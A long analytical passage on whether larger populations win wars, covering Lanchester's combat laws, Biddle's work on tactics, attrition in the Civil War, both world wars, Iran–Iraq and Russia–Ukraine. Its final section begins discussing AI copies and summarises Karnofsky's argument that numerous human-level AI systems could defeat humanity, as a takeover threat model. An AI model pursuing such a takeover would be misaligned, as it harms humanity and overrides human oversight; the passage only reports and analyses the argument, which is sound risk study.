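The Mongols could absorb their enemies in this way because those enemies quarreled among themselves. Jin and Song commanders who distrusted their own courts could keep their rank by joining the Mongols, and Muslim princes could take revenge on the caliph. Such recruits could also change sides again. In the 1350s Chinese rebels took over much of the south, and in 1368 one of their leaders, Zhu Yuanzhang, founded the Ming dynasty and drove Kublai's descendants back to Mongolia.

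## Numbers and the way forces are used in battle

In 1219 the Khwarazmian ruler spread his troops among his cities, which let the Mongols fight them one garrison at a time. How much an army loses by fighting in separate groups depends on how its soldiers fight. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked this out with two simple models during the First World War. Mikhail Osipov, a Russian officer, independently reached similar equations.

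### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 in the open, where everyone can shoot at any enemy, and each soldier has a 1 percent chance of hitting someone in an hour. In the first hour, the small army loses 30 men, or 3 percent of its strength, and the large army loses 10, or a third of a percent. The large army has three times as many men shooting and spreads its losses over three times as many men, so the small army's soldiers would have to hit nine times as often for both armies to lose the same percentage of their men.

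The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b the number of enemies each soldier puts out of action per hour. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides shows that

aA² − bB²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, A's army cannot reach zero first, so it wins any fight to the finish. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law.

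Now suppose the two sides cannot see each other and shell the area where they think the enemy is. A shell hits more men if there are more men in the area, so each side's losses also grow with its own numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

Here a and b measure hits per enemy in the area. Dividing one loss rate by the other gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant, and an army's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. Under this linear law, the large army has three times as many guns but also gives the enemy three times as many targets. Hand-to-hand fighting gives the same result if each soldier faces one opponent and the surplus men wait their turn.

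| Numerical advantage of the large army | Effectiveness the small army needs, linear law | Effectiveness the small army needs, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

Osipov compared his equations with many historical battles. According to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), he thought an exponent of 3/2 suited large battles better than 2. An army outnumbered three to one would then need to be about five times as effective.

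In the product P × m × d × q, which gave a state's force in the theatre, doubling the number of soldiers has the same effect as doubling their effectiveness. That is correct under the linear law. Under the square law, doubling the number of soldiers is worth as much as quadrupling their effectiveness, so the product understates the value of numbers in such battles.

The square law also implies that an army split into N equal parts, which the enemy meets one after another, has only 1/N of its original strength (MacKay 2005, *Lanchester combat models*). If 1,000 soldiers, each four times as effective as their opponents, face 3,000 of them at once, the 1,000 lose and about 2,240 of their opponents survive. If they instead meet the 3,000 in three successive groups of 1,000, they destroy all three and have 500 men left.

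A large force can also be too crowded to use all its weapons at once. MacKay considers a small, very effective force facing an enemy so numerous that only a few can bring their weapons to bear. The small force finds targets everywhere, and the fight follows something close to the linear law, at least until its losses mount. The larger side should therefore try to get all its men into action together, which the smaller side should try to prevent.

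### How the laws fit real battles

Testing these laws requires daily figures for both sides' strength and losses, which few armies recorded well. Researchers have assembled such figures for Kursk, where Germany attacked Soviet forces in July 1943, and for the Ardennes, where it attacked the Western Allies in December 1944. The table uses results that Pincombe and colleagues report from earlier studies to show how much of the daily variation in losses each law explains. Under the logarithmic law, an army's losses depend only on its own size.

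| Data | Linear law | Square law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kursk, counting only troops in action that day | 62% | 29% | 54% |
| Kursk, weighting troops and weapons together | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Ardennes, weighting troops and weapons together | about 30% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Ardennes, soldiers only | under 10% | under 10% | under 10% |

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, conclude that none of the Lanchester laws fits particularly well and that it hardly matters which one an analyst picks. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) reports that the equations failed on both sets of data.

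In the Battle of Kursk, the type of fighting mattered more than the size of the armies. When researchers divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, every attrition law explained about 80 percent of the variation in losses. But so did a model that ignored army size and used only the average losses in each phase.

Pincombe and colleagues found in the Kursk records that, from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had no relation to how many German soldiers were in the battle. Soviet losses, however, correlated closely (0.89) with that amount multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers. Losses thus depended on how much the enemy fired and how many men were there to hit, roughly as the linear law requires, but adding soldiers did not increase the amount of fire.

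Numbers may still have mattered at Kursk. Commanders send more men where they expect heavy fighting, which can make an army's losses appear to depend on its own size. The tests also use day-to-day changes, so they cannot show what would have happened if one side had been three times as large. MacKay suspects that the laws fit badly because well-documented battles are usually a string of small engagements, whereas the equations describe one continuous fight. The equations are better for working out when numbers should matter than for forecasting a battle.

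### Surviving long enough to use numbers

In Lanchester's model, soldiers stand in the open and shoot until one side is gone. By 1914, machine guns and rapid-firing artillery had made fighting this way suicidal. Biddle argues that by 1918 the main armies had converged on a set of methods for moving and fighting under such fire, which he calls the modern system.

Attackers can move in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, staying out of sight where possible and far enough apart that one shell cannot kill many of them. While some move, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down, a tactic called suppression. Junior leaders choose the route because a general miles away cannot see the ditches and walls along the way. Defenders can also hide, spread their positions over several miles, and hold troops in reserve. An attacker who breaks the front line then meets another behind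 it, and the reserves have time to reach the point of attack.

In Lanchester's terms, an army that hides well lowers its enemy's effectiveness. Under the square law, an army outnumbered three to one could fight on equal terms by exposing its men to a ninth as much fire. A large army that does not hide may lose most of its men before they can do much damage. Biddle therefore argues that superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides fight.

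The historian Trevor Dupuy noticed that although weapons have become far deadlier since 1600, the average share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle has mostly fallen. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, attributes the decline to changes in how people fight, above all armies spreading out.

Any army can read about these methods in published manuals, but many cannot carry them out. Conscripts who serve briefly may not have time to learn them. A dictator may be afraid to let junior officers act on their own, and a small country may be unwilling to give up ground to an invader while its reserves assemble.

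### Michael and Goodwood

Biddle tested theories based on weapons and numbers against battles where they should have worked best. According to those theories, Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918, should have failed. The Germans had hardly any tanks and only a small advantage in numbers across the whole Western Front, where trenches and artillery had stopped nearly every attack for three years. But their infantry used the new methods against British defences that were too shallow and had too few troops in reserve. They advanced as much as 40 miles in two weeks before they outran their guns and supplies.

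Operation Goodwood, a British attack near Caen in Normandy in July 1944, failed even though the British had far more tanks than the Germans and attacked after a bombardment by some 2,000 aircraft. The tanks of three armoured divisions advanced on a narrow front, exposed and with little infantry beside them, into a hidden defence about ten miles deep. They gained around seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

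In Operation Michael in 1918, the Germans were helped by fog and by massing well over twice as many divisions as the British had where they attacked. But the British and French had also greatly outnumbered the Germans on the Somme in 1916, and they took more than four months to advance about six miles. A local advantage in numbers was probably necessary for Michael's success, but it had not been enough on the Somme.

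Because the Germans did better than expected in both battles, these two cases cannot show whether the modern system or some other German strength was responsible. From August 1918, the British and French used similar methods to drive the Germans back, which helps separate the two explanations.

### 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a larger Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

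*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) rejects the idea that the Iraqis simply gave up. These Republican Guard troops returned fire and even counterattacked after dark. But they had made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observers gave no warning. Many crews had left their vehicles because they feared air attack, and some ran for the air-raid shelters when the first tank shells landed.

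Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, so Biddle could change one thing at a time and rerun the simulation.

| Version of the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning but don't dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in and have warning | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
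| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis have warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| American formation is strung out | more than 25 |

Correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes made almost no difference, but when both were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles. Thermal sights let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres farther through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could. But a properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its crew sees a target, so the Americans would have had nothing to shoot at until they were close.

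Lanchester's square law fits the real battle only if each American vehicle was more than ninety times as effective as an Iraqi one. In the simulation, the same American force lost more vehicles than it destroyed once the Iraqis had dug in and received a warning. Effectiveness in Lanchester's equations therefore depends on what the enemy does as well as on the tank and its crew.

A simulation's results depend on what its builders assumed about seeing and hitting targets. Biddle acknowledges that it is no substitute for real events, but he also has evidence from training exercises and the Gulf War. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a resident force with imitation Soviet tanks almost always beat visiting American units, which had the same tanks that won at 73 Easting, no doubt partly because the resident force knew the ground. In the Gulf War, the US Marines fought mainly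 with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

Biddle tested his theory on collections of battles as well as on the data on whole wars. No collection recorded how armies fought, so he used nationality as a rough substitute and checked indirect predictions, for example, that results should vary more as weapons improved. His theory passed most of these tests, while theories based on numbers or technology failed most of theirs. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because armies of different nationalities also differ in wealth, experience and much else.

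### Dupuy's disputed scores

Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure the quality of armies directly. His formula for combat power was

P = S × V × CEV,

where S is the strength of the troops and their weapons, V covers circumstances such as terrain, surprise and defensive positions, and CEV is the combat effectiveness value, a score for the quality of the force. He claimed that the side with greater combat power always wins once an analyst has taken everything into account.

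That claim is close to circular, since he calculated an army's CEV from how much better or worse it had done than S and V predicted. The results he wanted to predict were also partly subjective. The Dupuy Institute notes that his team chose the winner of each engagement by casualties, distance advanced and its own judgement of how far the commander had achieved his objective.

Dupuy's best-known finding was that German troops in the Second World War were about 20 percent more effective, man for man, than the British and Americans they fought. Critics objected that he had relied too much on battles involving Germany's better divisions. The historian Niklas Zetterling found errors in the data. The Dupuy Institute accepted that one error had raised the German scores slightly, but pointed out that correcting another, a miscount of artillery, would raise the scores.

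Even if the 20 percent figure is right, it would offset only a 20 percent advantage in numbers under the linear law, and slightly under 10 percent under the square law. An army outnumbered three to one would need an advantage at least ten times as large. So numbers can matter a great deal when two modern armies know how to fight. The enormous differences in effectiveness appear in battles like 73 Easting, where one side makes errors and the other has the weapons and skill to exploit them.

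### Armies from unequal societies

The political scientist Jason Lyall argues that ethnic inequality helps explain why some large armies fight badly. In *Divided Armies* (2020), he studied about 250 conventional wars since 1800 and gave each army an inequality score. He multiplied each ethnic group's share of the army by 0 if the state had treated the group as full members of the nation before the war, 0.5 if it had discriminated against them and 1 if it had violently repressed them, then added the results. An army with 60 percent full members, 20 percent from a group facing discrimination and 20 percent from a repressed group would score 0.3.

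Armies with higher inequality scores tended to do worse. They were more likely to lose more men than they killed, and more of their soldiers deserted or joined the enemy. Their commanders were also more likely to post troops behind the line to shoot anyone who retreated. Governments that repress minorities may have other faults that weaken their armies, so inequality probably does not explain the whole difference.

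Lanchester's equations do not account for soldiers' unwillingness to fight. Under the square law, a formula in MacKay implies that adding 50,000 men who never fire a shot to an army of 100,000 raises its strength by half, because the enemy wastes fire on them. The Mongols used captives in this way. But unwilling soldiers can also run, surrender or change sides, and guarding them takes men who could be fighting. An empire's census counts such people in full. The Mongols did well with conquered troops when they gave them rank and a share in victory, which fits Lyall's view that unequal treatment, rather than diversity, weakens an army.

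### Wealth, prediction and the three-to-one rule

Skill may depend largely on money. In a 2010 article, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley found that richer states usually outfought poorer ones soldier for soldier, and that wealth accounted for much of what other scholars had credited to democracy or culture. Rich countries have better-educated recruits and can pay for years of training. If he is right, his proxy, GDP times GDP per head, already captures part of what Biddle describes, but not all of it, since Japan was no richer per head than Russia in 1904, and Britain was richer than Germany in 1918.

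It is also hard to predict how well an army will fight. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports Biddle's own view that forecasts based on tactics and skill have a poor record. Many analysts overrated the Russian army before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Analysts can see some signs in advance, such as whether an army digs in its tanks or lets sergeants make decisions during exercises, but they have no agreed way to turn these into a number.

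Soldiers have long used the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. This implies that a defensive position multiplies effectiveness by three under the linear law and by nine under the square law. The Dupuy Institute notes that nobody has found good evidence for the rule. At Medina Ridge in 1991, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed it without a single American death. Such cases show that the ratio is not a strict requirement, but they are weaker evidence about the average attack, because commanders who attack without a large advantage in numbers usually believe they have some other advantage.

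### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has reopened the question of whether technology can replace soldiers. By 2025, small drones watched and struck almost anything that moved within several miles of the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated early that year that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

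Some analysts conclude that massed troops have lost most of their value, because a few drone crews can now stop an attack that once required a battalion. Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the war in Ukraine was less of a break with the past than it looked. Tank loss rates were not unusual by the standards of the world wars, and armies were responding as they had in 1918, by hiding, digging in and spreading out. Drones have become far more numerous since then, but armies still respond in much the same way.

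Under Lanchester's models, having more drones and crews should matter a great deal, because many operators can aim at the same target from miles apart, which is the condition for the square law. But a large army whose infantry must attack across the same ground in twos and threes loses much of the benefit of its size in any one fight. It can still keep sending more men, which matters more the longer the war lasts.

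Drones are also poor at holding ground. Ukraine has used them to cover stretches of the front where it had few infantry, but this cover weakens in bad weather or under electronic jamming. In autumn 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers slipped between scattered Ukrainian positions into the city of Pokrovsk and gathered there until there were enough of them to fight for it.

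## When numbers decide: long wars of attrition

Wars of attrition are the best evidence that population matters. In such a war, an army can lose more men than its enemy in every battle and still win if it can replace its losses for longer. Several of the largest wars since 1860 ended when the less populous side could no longer fill its ranks.

### How long each side can last

Let U be the number of people a state can still send to fight, L its yearly losses, and R the number of new recruits who become available each year, mostly young men reaching military age. The state can keep fighting for

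T = U / (L − R)

years. Suppose a small state has a pool of 1 million men and gains 50,000 a year, while a large state has three times as many of both.

| | Small state's yearly losses | Large state's yearly losses | Small state lasts | Large state lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fighting, losses 2 to 1 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 5 years | 8.6 years |
| Heavy fighting, losses 3 to 1 | 250,000 | 750,000 | 5 years | 5 years |
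| Light fighting, losses 2 to 1 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 40 years | indefinitely |

A state with a third of its enemy's military manpower has to inflict three times as many losses as it suffers to last equally long. In light fighting, though, new recruits replace most of the losses, and neither side runs out of men in a war of any likely length.

Under Lanchester's square law, if the small state's soldiers face three times their number, they must be nine times as effective as the enemy's to inflict three times the losses they suffer. If bad roads keep the two armies at the front equal in size, they need to be only three times as effective.

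Under the formula, an army fights to its last man, but most armies break long before that. The formula also doesn't give the size of U. A state's usable pool excludes the people it needs on farms and in factories, those it can't equip and those who refuse to go, so it can be a small fraction of the population.

The next table compares population ratios, which are roughly the loss ratios each smaller side needed, with the loss ratios it achieved. The death figures are estimates and include deaths from disease and in captivity.

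| War | Population, larger side to smaller | Military deaths, larger side to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| American Civil War, free people only | 4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Western Front, Britain and France against Germany | 1.3 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 |
| Soviet Union against Germany | 2.2 to 1 | at least 2.3 to 1 |
| Iran against Iraq | 3 to 1 | perhaps 2 to 1 |

Only the Civil War fits the simple account well. Iraq fell short of the casualty ratio it needed to offset Iran's larger population, but Iran still did not win. Germany roughly achieved the ratio it needed against the Soviet Union and lost anyway.

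### The American Civil War

In 1860 the states that stayed in the Union had about 22 million people and the eleven that seceded had about 9 million, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. But 3.5 million of those Southerners were enslaved, and the Confederacy did not try to enlist them until the last weeks of the war. It drew its soldiers from 5.6 million free people, so the Union's advantage in potential soldiers was about 4 to 1.

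About 2.1 million men, roughly 10 percent of the Union's population, served the Union, and perhaps 850,000, roughly 15 percent of free Southerners, served the Confederacy. The Confederacy could mobilize such a large share because enslaved people grew its food and dug its fortifications. As Union armies advanced, however, about half a million of them escaped to Union lines. Nearly 200,000 Black men, most of them from slave states, served in the Union army and navy. Those who had escaped before enlisting strengthened the Union's forces after already reducing the Confederacy's workforce.

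By the traditional count, 360,000 Union and 260,000 Confederate soldiers died in the American Civil War, most of them from disease. The historian J. David Hacker estimated from census records a total of about 750,000, but his method cannot reliably divide the deaths between the two sides. By the traditional figures, the Union lost 1.6 percent of its people and the Confederacy 4.6 percent of its free people.

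The campaign in Virginia in May and June 1864 shows attrition most clearly. Ulysses Grant lost about 55,000 of his 120,000 men, and Robert E. Lee about 33,000 of his 65,000. Each lost around half his army, but only Grant received enough reinforcements to keep attacking.

The North also made about nine tenths of the country's manufactured goods and blockaded Southern ports. Confederate armies often lacked food and shoes because the railways were wearing out and Union troops held much of the farmland, though they seldom lost a battle for lack of rifles. By early 1865 more than half of the men on the Confederate rolls were absent, many because their families were hungry, so the shortage of supplies helped cause the shortage of soldiers.

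Politics almost kept the Union from using its advantage in numbers. In August 1864, after heavy casualties in Grant's army, Abraham Lincoln expected to lose the presidential election to the Democrats, whose platform called for an armistice. The capture of Atlanta in early September revived his campaign.

### The Western Front after 1916

At Verdun in 1916, France and Germany each suffered more than 300,000 casualties. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, later claimed he had meant to bleed the French army to death. France had only about 60 percent of Germany's population, so even equal losses would have worn it down first. But Britain was by then fielding a mass army too, and the two allies together had 86 million people at home, compared with Germany's 67 million.

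Over the whole war, Britain and France probably lost about four men for every three Germans who died on the Western Front, close to the ratio of their combined population to Germany's. Neither side was clearly winning by attrition. Russia's collapse in 1917 let Germany move about 40 divisions to the west.

The United States entered the war in April 1917 with 103 million people, which raised the Allies' population advantage to 2.8 to 1. But the country had so few trained soldiers that this advantage took more than a year to show at the front. *The War with Germany*, an official American summary from 1919, gives the number of riflemen on each side.

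| 1918 | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1.25 million | 1.57 million |
| 1 July | 1.56 million | 1.41 million |
| 1 November | 1.49 million | 0.87 million |

Germany attacked in March 1918 because it expected to be hopelessly outnumbered by 1919. It suffered nearly a million casualties in its offensives by July, while around 10,000 Americans landed in France every day. The Americans did less of the fighting than the French and British, and about 50,000 Americans died in battle. Their arrival probably mattered most because it pushed Germany into attacking and let the Allies use reserves they would otherwise have saved for 1919.

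American manpower depended on other countries' industry. American troops used mostly French artillery and aircraft, and about half of them crossed the Atlantic in British ships. The Allies built 2.6 times as many aircraft as Germany and its partners and about 8,900 tanks to their 100, although the German side made more guns. The Allied blockade also left Germans short of food.

In the First World War, both sides came close to collapse before they ran out of men. Soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused orders to attack in 1917. The French army recovered, but in the last months of 1918 more than 350,000 German soldiers surrendered.

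### Germany against the Soviet Union

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan won against richer enemies because they fought better. From 1942 the war became one of attrition, in which output and population counted for more than skill. The output of the main Allied powers rose from two to three times that of the Axis between 1941 and 1944, mostly because of American growth.

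The Soviet Union did not share in this advantage. The table uses Harrison's figures for population, forces and production.

| | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1938 (Germany with Austria) | 167 million | 75 million |
| Population outside German occupation in 1942 | about 105 million | 75 million |
| Armed forces in 1943 | 11.9 million | 9.5 million |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns built in 1942 | 24,400 | 6,200 |

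Soviet output in 1942 was about two thirds of Germany's. By then Germany had overrun land where more than a third of the Soviet population had lived. This cut the Soviet population advantage from 2.2:1 to about 1.4:1, or slightly more counting those who fled east.

Barber and Harrison (2006), in *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945*, put Red Army deaths at 8.7 million at least. The true figure may be well over a million higher, because German records show 3.3 million deaths among Soviet prisoners and Soviet figures show only 1.8 million. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated German military deaths at 5.3 million on all fronts. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* credits the Red Army with about 70 percent of German battle deaths, which would be about 3.7 million of Overmans's total.

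On these figures, at least 2.3 Soviet soldiers died for every German killed in the east, slightly more than the prewar population ratio of 2.2. If the two countries had fought alone, they might have run out of men at about the same time. Including German deaths on other fronts lowers the ratio to about 1.6 to 1, too low for Germany to outlast the Soviet Union. This estimate leaves out Germany's allies, whose troops also fought and died in the east. It also leaves out changes over time. Soviet losses were worst in the first 18 months, and the Red Army could later conscript men in the territory it recovered.

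Soviet soldiers also needed weapons. Harrison (1998) calculates in *The Soviet Union* that defence took 61 percent of GDP in 1943, up from 17 percent in 1940. Factories made a few standard models in enormous numbers, and output per worker in the defence industry tripled between 1940 and 1944. Civilian output collapsed, and by 1942 the economy was close to failing.

The tsar's government could not get enough grain from its peasants in the First World War. In the Second, Stalin's government took it from collective farms, whether or not enough was left for the farmers. Millions starved, but soldiers and arms workers generally ate. Harrison doubts that the Soviet Union could have survived with the economy of 1914, even though the country's population was large in both wars.

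Foreign aid, mainly American supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in both 1943 and 1944, according to Barber and Harrison. The aid mattered because it came when the Soviet economy had nothing to spare. If all of it went to defence in 1943, it reduced the share of domestic output the war required from 61 percent to 51. Harrison considers the growth of aid necessary for the Soviet counteroffensives of that year. Much of it was trucks, food and other goods that let Soviet industry concentrate on weapons.

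Barber and Harrison conclude that "military mass" decided the war in the east. Both armies kept fighting however badly the war went, partly because each expected terrible treatment in captivity, so victory went to the army that was larger, better equipped and more able to absorb losses.

The historian Phillips O'Brien disputes the importance of the land battles. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), he argues that Germany put most of its arms production into aircraft, ships, submarines and air defence, and only a small part into tanks. British and American air and sea power then destroyed factories, fuel and transport, so much German equipment never reached a battle. Harrison's figures give this view some support. Germany built 34,100 combat aircraft in 1944, almost three times as many as in 1942, but it had too little fuel to train pilots or keep the planes flying.

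O'Brien is partly measuring something different from Barber and Harrison. Most German soldiers killed in battle died fighting the Red Army, while a large part of Germany's industrial effort went into fighting Britain and the United States. O'Brien's argument matters to the question of population because bombers and warships require a great deal of industry and relatively few people. Between 1942 and 1944 the Soviet Union supplied half of the Allies' military manpower but only 15 percent of their output, and it is doubtful that it could have won without allies who supplied most of the output.

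### Iran against Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, when Iran had about 39 million people and Iraq about 13 million. By mid-1982, Iranian volunteers had helped drive the Iraqis out of most of the land they had taken. Iran then invaded Iraq and spent six years trying to break through, mainly near the southern city of Basra.

Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 600,000 for Iran and from about 100,000 to well over 250,000 for Iraq. Most pairs of estimates imply that Iraq inflicted fewer than three deaths for each one it suffered, so according to the formula, it should have run out of men first.

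Iran never turned its larger population into a larger army during the Iran-Iraq War. By 1988 Iraq had about a million men under arms, or 6 percent of its people, while Iran had perhaps 650,000, or 1.3 percent. Iraq paid for its army with loans and gifts from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and bought weapons from the Soviet Union and France. Iran had American aircraft and tanks acquired under the shah, but after revolutionaries overthrew him in 1979 it could not easily buy spare parts for them. Sending more men would have produced more infantry without tanks or air support.

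Iraq also used chemical weapons, which Iran was poorly equipped to withstand. After an Iranian offensive near Basra failed in early 1987 with tens of thousands of casualties, fewer Iranians volunteered. In April 1988 Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula in about two days, and by August Iran had accepted a ceasefire that left the border roughly where it had been. Iran's larger population had helped to save it from defeat but was not enough to conquer Iraq, which had a third as many people.

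### Russia and Ukraine up to late 2026

Russia has about 145 million people. Ukraine had about 41 million before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, but emigration and occupation have left perhaps 30 million in the territory its government controls. Russia's advantage has therefore grown from about 3.5 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1.

Russia has used little of its population advantage over Ukraine. Kluge (2026), in *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine*, estimates from federal budget data that about 550,000 contract soldiers and fewer than 170,000 mobilized men were fighting in Ukraine, or about half a percent of Russia's population. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers, or nearly 3 percent of its remaining population, though many were far from the front.

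Russia drafted 300,000 men in the autumn of 2022 and has since relied mostly on volunteers who sign up for money. The number of soldiers it can raise therefore depends more on how many men will accept its offer than on how many are of military age. Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026*, counts 234,000 new contracts from January to August, down from 260,000 in the same months of 2025, despite higher payments and more coercion. The average signing bonus had reached 2.4 million roubles (about €27,000), 60 percent more than at the beginning of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Recrutările în armata lui Putin scad cu 11%*. Some regions can no longer afford these bonuses, and Mordovia cut its own from 3 million roubles to 800,000 in September.

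The official recruitment figures are higher than Kluge's. Defence24's *They're losing more than they're recruiting* (2026) reports that a deputy defence minister claimed 365,000 contracts by 18 November, compared with Kluge's estimate of 315,000.

Kluge estimates that Russia signed 34,000 military contracts in October. Infobae's *Rusia pierde más tropas de las que recluta* (2026) compares this with the Ukrainian General Staff's count of more than 54,000 Russians killed or wounded that month, and with 41,000 losses that Ukraine had confirmed visually. Both counts come from Russia's enemy, but Antena 3 cites a Western intelligence estimate of about 50,000 a month.

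Some of the wounded return to duty, so these figures do not mean that the Russian army shrank by 20,000 men in October. It shrank only if more than 34,000 of the 54,000, or about 63 percent, were lost for good. In Ukrainian statistics cited by Infobae, deaths alone make up 60 to 70 percent of Russian losses, but the drone forces' own October figures in Defence24 imply slightly under half. At 45 percent, the army shrank if more than about a third of the wounded could not return. It was probably shrinking, but perhaps by only several thousand men a month. Ukraine's count for November was higher, at 68,104, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026).

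The best evidence on Russian deaths comes from records that hackers took from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Journalists removed duplicates from millions of anonymous death records and checked them against inheritance cases, court rulings and their own list of named dead, according to Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026). They found at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September 2026. Because registration can take years, they also estimated the unregistered deaths statistically, which brought the total to about 700,000. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026) reports that Rosstat denies the hackers obtained its data. It also reports that fewer than 10 percent of more than 160,000 soldiers reported missing later turned up alive, which supports counting most of the missing as dead.

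Evidence on Ukrainian losses is much weaker. Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026) cites a July estimate of 525,000 to 625,000 casualties, including 125,000 to 150,000 deaths, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Zelensky had said in February that at least 55,000 had been killed, not counting the missing.

| Basis of comparison | Russian losses per Ukrainian loss |
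|---|---|
| CSIS estimate of killed and wounded | 2 to 2.5 |
| Mediazona's Russian deaths and CSIS's Ukrainian deaths | about 5 |

The CSIS ratio in the first row comes from the Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties* (2026). The second row is probably too favorable to Ukraine, because nobody has examined its death records as thoroughly as Russia's, and CSIS made its estimate before the leak. A loss ratio of 5 to 1 would roughly match the population ratio, but at 2 to 1 Ukraine would run out of men long before a fully mobilized Russia did.

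Ukraine also struggles to fill its ranks. It drafts men only from the age of 25, and its defence minister told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

Russia's larger supply of recruits helped it advance slowly through 2024 and 2025, but it made no significant gains in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, estimated that Russia lost 1,298 men for each square kilometre it took or infiltrated in June 2026, compared with 68 a year earlier. In October Russia lost slightly more land than it gained. Tactics, drones, and Western money and weapons for Ukraine account for much of the change.

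Russia's population advantage of nearly 5 to 1 over Ukraine has so far not been enough to win the war in more than four and a half years. The advantage could still matter, because Russia could order another draft. Michael Kofman, a Carnegie Endowment analyst quoted by Antena 3, warns that without a draft or better recruitment, Russia's forces will begin to run down and become vulnerable. A draft would bring in men quickly, but the government would have to equip them and accept a political risk it has avoided since 2022.

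### What a larger population needs in order to win

Numbers can decide a war only if the two armies are fairly similar in effectiveness. The Union could sustain the loss of 1.4 men for each Confederate lost, and the Soviet Union could barely sustain 2.3 for each German. If either had lost 20 men for each enemy soldier, its population would not have been large enough to sustain the losses.

The war must also last long enough for the larger side to mobilize. France fell in six weeks in 1940, before its empire or Britain's could contribute much. After entering the First World War in 1917, the United States needed more than a year to put a large army in France, and it had that time only because the French and British held the front.

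The larger side must also be able to reach its enemy. Union armies could march into Virginia and Georgia, and the Red Army could advance overland to Berlin, but Russia in 1905 had no fleet left to carry its army to Japan.

Those called up need food, weapons and transport, and Iran could not supply as many soldiers as its population could have provided. Finally, the government has to survive the losses. Lincoln's government narrowly did, but the tsar's fell in 1917 with millions of men still in uniform.

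A populous state that meets all these conditions usually also has a productive economy and a capable government, so it is hard to say how much of its victory came from population alone. Harrison thinks that size decided the Second World War but that a large GDP was worth more than a large population. China had three times as many people as the Japanese empire and a larger total output, yet its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Britain had about a ninth of China's population and imported much of its food, but it mobilized for six years without a serious breakdown in supply.

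## How AI copies are counted and what is inferred from the count

An AI copy is one running instance of a trained model. A developer can copy a model in minutes, whereas a country needs about twenty years to raise a new generation of soldiers. The developer can run as many copies at once as its computers allow. Some writers on AI risk therefore estimate how many copies could exist and compare that number with human populations.

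### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly worried about an AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than skilled humans could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He leaves aside whether they would try.

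Karnofsky starts from the fact that training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, while running the finished model on a single task takes very little. In training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. He compares the model to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs a user almost nothing to run.

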